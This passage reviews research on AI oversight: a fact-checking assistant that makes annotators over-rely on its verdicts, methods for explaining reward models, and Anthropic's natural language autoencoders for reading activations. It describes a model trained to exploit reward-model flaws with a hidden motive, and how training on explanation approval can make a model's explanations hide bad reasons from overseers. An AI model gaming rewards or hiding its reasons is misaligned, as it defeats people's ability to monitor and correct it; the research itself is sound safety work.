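The researchers also built a fact-checking model. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, picks out quotes as evidence, writes its reasoning and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave that verdict, so 31 out of 50 would give 0.62.

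The model was right more often than the crowd workers, even when a majority vote combined several people's answers. On the sentences where it was least confident, however, the majority vote was better. The figures for the confident cases follow from the other two rows:

| Sentences | Number | Model right | Majority of annotators right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence above 0.62 | 1,638 | about 92% | about 82% |
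| Confidence of 0.62 or less | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

Jain and colleagues therefore used the model's answer when its confidence was above 0.62 and the majority vote otherwise. This raised accuracy to 89.3% and got about 30 more sentences right than the model alone (p = 0.012). They chose the threshold using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

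The division helps because the break-even ratio differs between the two groups. To break even on the confident cases, reviewers would have to be about 12 times as likely to overturn a wrong verdict from the model as a right one. On the other cases, a ratio of about 1.5 is enough. But the model was also wrong on about 125 of the confident cases, and under this rule no annotator would see them. Uncertainty sampling misses confident errors in the same way.

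### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues then compared nine kinds of help with no help, using a separate group of about 72 people for each. The table shows how often individual annotators were right on the 280 low-confidence sentences:

| What annotators saw | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | no significant change | no significant change |
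| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | significantly worse than without help |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% | significantly worse than without help |
| Two opposing arguments | no significant change | no significant change |

Showing the model's reasoning and verdicts caused over-reliance. It helped people most when the model was right and harmed them most when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Displaying the model's confidence did not prevent this, even though the interface described that confidence as low. Showing only the overall verdict and the confidence also caused over-reliance (p = 0.042).

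Search results with quoted evidence were the only kind of help that significantly improved overall accuracy, to 73.3% (p = 0.023). In terms of the break-even ratio, people without help were 2.1 times as likely to disagree with a wrong verdict as with a right one, and people with evidence were 3.1 times as likely. Neither group saw the verdict, but disagreeing with it unknowingly has the same effect on accuracy as deliberately overruling it.

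This fits Guo and colleagues' proof that an explanation computed from a case and its prediction adds no new information about the case. A quote from a website adds facts that the sentence does not contain. The assistant's research was therefore the most useful part of its output, while the parts that explained its decision made people too trusting.

The benefit of evidence is less certain than the harm from reasoning and verdicts. A single p-value of 0.023 is modest support when nine kinds of help are compared. In a follow-up, 264 people used the evidence, and their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the low-confidence sentences. Combining these votes with the model's confident verdicts gave 91.3% accuracy, compared with 89.3% for the earlier annotators without help. But people from the earlier experiments could take part again, and the follow-up had no concurrent group working without help.

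Practice may account for some of the gain. In a third round, individual annotators without help were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first. Combining their majority vote with the model's verdicts gave 90.3% accuracy. Showing annotators evidence no longer made a significant difference (p = 0.65), and showing them everything, including the model's verdicts and confidence, lowered accuracy (p = 0.004). A project using such an assistant would have to keep testing it as its annotators improve.

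Fact-checking also suits this kind of study because somebody can establish the right answer. When annotators judge whether a response is helpful or tactful, there is often no right answer to check against, so it is much harder to tell whether an assistant has misled them.

### What does a reward model reward?

Explanations can also show what a reward model has learned from the annotators' choices. *RewardExplainer* (2026), by He, Wu and colleagues, trains a language model to explain why a reward model scored one answer higher than another. Each explanation names a property of the higher-scoring answer that somebody could add or remove.

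To test an explanation, a second language model edits both answers. It adds the property named in the explanation to the lower-scoring answer, whose score should rise, and removes it from the higher-scoring one, whose score should fall. For the request "Why can cattle fly?", the proposed explanation was that the reward model prefers a direct answer before any context. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the weaker answer raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0. Moving the direct answer to the end of the better one lowered its score from 7.1 to 5.8. Such edits can also change other properties. The weaker answer had been muddled about whether cattle have wings, so the new opening made it clearer as well as more direct.

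The explainer first learns to imitate explanations by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. It then generates several explanations for each pair of answers, and training makes it more likely to produce the ones that pass both tests and less likely to produce the others. The reward model stays the same throughout.

The table gives the range of results across three reward models. In the last column, a language model read an explanation and had to say which answer it fitted better:

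| Source of the explanation | Passed both tests | Pointed to the higher-scoring answer |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier method with a fixed list of properties | 19–23% | 72–74% |
| GPT-4o | 35–38% | 75–79% |
| RewardExplainer, first stage only | 25–40% | 61–80% |
| RewardExplainer, both stages | 38–48% | 82–92% |

Feedback from the reward model clearly improved the explanations, yet more than half still failed at least one test. The gap between the columns shows that an explanation can correctly describe how two answers differ without identifying what caused the difference in score. Language models did all the editing and judging here, so it remains open whether human annotators could use the explanations to notice a fault.

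He and colleagues did use them to correct faults. They used 50 pairs of answers to identify six properties that one reward model seemed to favour without good reason, including padding, formal language and repeating the user's own words. They then took pairs in which people had preferred one answer and rewrote the rejected answer to include one of these properties. Retraining on these pairs teaches the reward model that the property does not make an answer better, much as CAIPI's altered copies break the link between a grey patch and a digit.

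The table shows accuracy on a benchmark of answers that exploit superficial preferences. As a control, the researchers retrained each reward model on the same amount of ordinary preference data:

| Reward model | Before | Ordinary data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

More than half of the improvement came from additional training of any kind. The targeted data added another 3.1, 2.5 and 0.4 points. On a test of general judging ability, one reward model improved by 1.7 points and the other two lost 1.3 and 0.4.

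Somebody still has to decide which properties are irrelevant. One of the six was a precise statement of uncertainty, which can make a weak answer look credible but is also what a careful expert would give. In this study a language model filtered the candidate properties, so its biases may have influenced which ones counted as faults.

### Tracing a bad answer to earlier choices

Liu and colleagues look for the annotators' choices that led to an unsatisfactory answer. A reward model turns each answer into a list of numbers φ, called features, and scores the answer with a weighted sum of them. For each pair the annotators compared, the method subtracts the rejected answer's features from the preferred answer's. Training gives these differences high scores, so an answer whose features resemble them should also score highly.

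Suppose there are two features, with weights of 1 and 0.5, and the bad answer has features (2, 1). Two earlier choices have the differences (3, 0) and (1, 2), which average to (2, 1). The differences score 3 and 2, so the bad answer scores their average, 2.5. The method would report these two choices as the explanation. In general, it starts with the difference nearest to the answer's features and adds the next nearest until some weighted average matches them. If no weighted average can match the features exactly, the target is the closest point that a weighted average can reach.

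The explanation depends partly on how the reward model represents answers. Adding the same amount to a feature of every answer would leave the differences between answers and the preferences unchanged, but it would change the bad answer's value for that feature and could change the method's choices. Similarly, the chart in the income example changed with how marital status was coded.

The program then reverses the reward model's training on the choices it has found. It uses the reward model's new scores to retrain the language model on the requests that had produced bad answers, while a penalty keeps the language model's other answers close to what they were. Liu and colleagues tested this on dialogue and summarisation with small language models of 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. For each task, they looked for bad answers to 500 requests, using a ready-made reward model and a threshold based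 on human judgements.

When GPT-4 compared answers with those from before RLHF, it preferred the answers after ordinary RLHF in 67–71% of cases and the answers after the correction in 73–80%. Scores from the ready-made reward model also improved, but that model had picked out the bad answers, so GPT-4 is the more independent judge.

Liu and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that the explanations are faithful, but this evidence is only indirect, because the correction also gave the language model extra training on the requests where it had done badly. Reversing the training on an equal number of randomly chosen pairs would show how much the explanations contribute. Showing the selected choices to annotators first, as CINCER does with suspicious labels, would also be useful, because some may be mistakes and others may be sound judgements that the reward model applied too widely.

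### Turning internal activity into text

A language model's calculations pass through layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called an activation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) of the AI company Anthropic describe a way to translate these numbers into text. They start with two copies of the model they want to explain:

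1. The verbaliser receives an activation h and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
2. The reconstructor receives only this text and produces a new activation ĥ.
3. Training rewards the verbaliser for text from which the reconstructor can rebuild h, and trains the reconstructor to rebuild it more accurately.

The quality of the match is

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

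The formula doesn't require the text to be readable, and in some early runs the text degenerated into nonsense while the match improved. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries by another language model, which they had asked to imagine what a model would be "thinking" at the end of a passage. This brought the match to between 0.3 and 0.4 before the main training began. It also taught the verbaliser early on to write text that sounds like an account of a model's thoughts, whether or not it is one.

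### What a good match proves

A good match proves that the text carries much of the information in the activation, but not that the text is complete or that every statement in it is true. An explanation can omit a hidden shortcut that accounts for 1% of the variation in the activations and still score 0.8, and the reconstructor can learn to ignore false statements.

The information might also be in the wording of the explanations rather than their meaning, as in a code. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The match became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the meaning a reader would understand.

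False statements are a bigger problem. The explanations contained false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, which stayed about the same throughout training even as the match improved. One explanation for a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several points in a text were more reliable. Deleting a true claim usually damaged the match more than deleting a false one, but not consistently enough to show whether an individual claim was true.

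A reader can check claims about the input against the input itself. Claims about what the model is planning or has recognised are harder to check, so the researchers tested some of them by intervening. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about a carrot, and the explanation at the end of the first line mentioned "rabbit" as a rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. The model then changed its rhyme as intended about half of the time. Like pasting the copyright tag onto the Ferrari, this test shows that the explanation had picked up something that influences the output.

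The explanations also helped find a fault in training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English requests in Russian or another language. The explanations referred to the other language long before the model used it, which suggested that the model was treating the user as a foreign speaker. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the request into English but left the answer in the original language.

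A harder test used a model that researchers had trained to exploit the supposed flaws of reward models, for example by putting chocolate in recipes. An AI agent had to discover the motive behind the model's odd behaviour without access to the training data. These explanations clearly helped the agent, but it still failed in most attempts. It succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with them and in less than 3% with other tools, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers.

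The method is also hard to use on long texts. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) for each activation, so reading every activation becomes impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Users then have to choose where to look, and may miss the relevant place.

Anthropic's interpretability team nevertheless sees a growing need to monitor models through their activations. Lindsey (2026) explains in December's *Interpretability team priorities update* that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may reveal fewer problems. This makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect activations. In May, Anthropic called one such tool, natural language autoencoders, impractical for large-scale monitoring during training. Its researchers also try to confirm what the autoencoders'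 explanations suggest by independent methods before fully trusting it.

### Training a model to give acceptable explanations

If a model is rewarded when annotators approve of its explanations, approval can rise because the model has stopped relying on bad reasons or because its explanations no longer show them. Training that measures only approval rewards the model in both cases. Penalties on saliency maps had a similar problem, since they could improve the maps more than the models.

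Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and has a bad reason for 100 of them. At first, its explanations reveal 80 of the bad reasons and raise a false alarm about 45 of the other answers. Of the remaining 875 answers, whose explanations look acceptable, 20 (2.3%) have a bad reason. Now suppose that training for approval changes the explanations but not the reasons, so that the explanations reveal only 10 of the bad reasons and still raise 45 false alarms. Of the 945 answers with acceptable explanations, 90 (9.5%) now have a bad reason. This is almost the same as the 10% among all answers, so an acceptable explanation is now little help to an annotator in judging whether the model's reason is good.

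Annotators may not notice the change. In the fact-checking study, the model's reasoning and verdicts made people more likely to accept a wrong answer. If annotators reward the explanations that convince them, training will favour convincing explanations over informative ones.

RewardExplainer and natural language autoencoders avoid this problem in their own training. Both leave the model they explain unchanged and reward the explainer for agreeing with that model's behavior or activations, without needing an annotator's approval. Developers could lose this advantage if they then trained the model itself until its explanations looked acceptable. They can instead use the explanations to look for the cause of an unwanted behavior and correct it, as with the mistranslated training examples behind the Russian answers.
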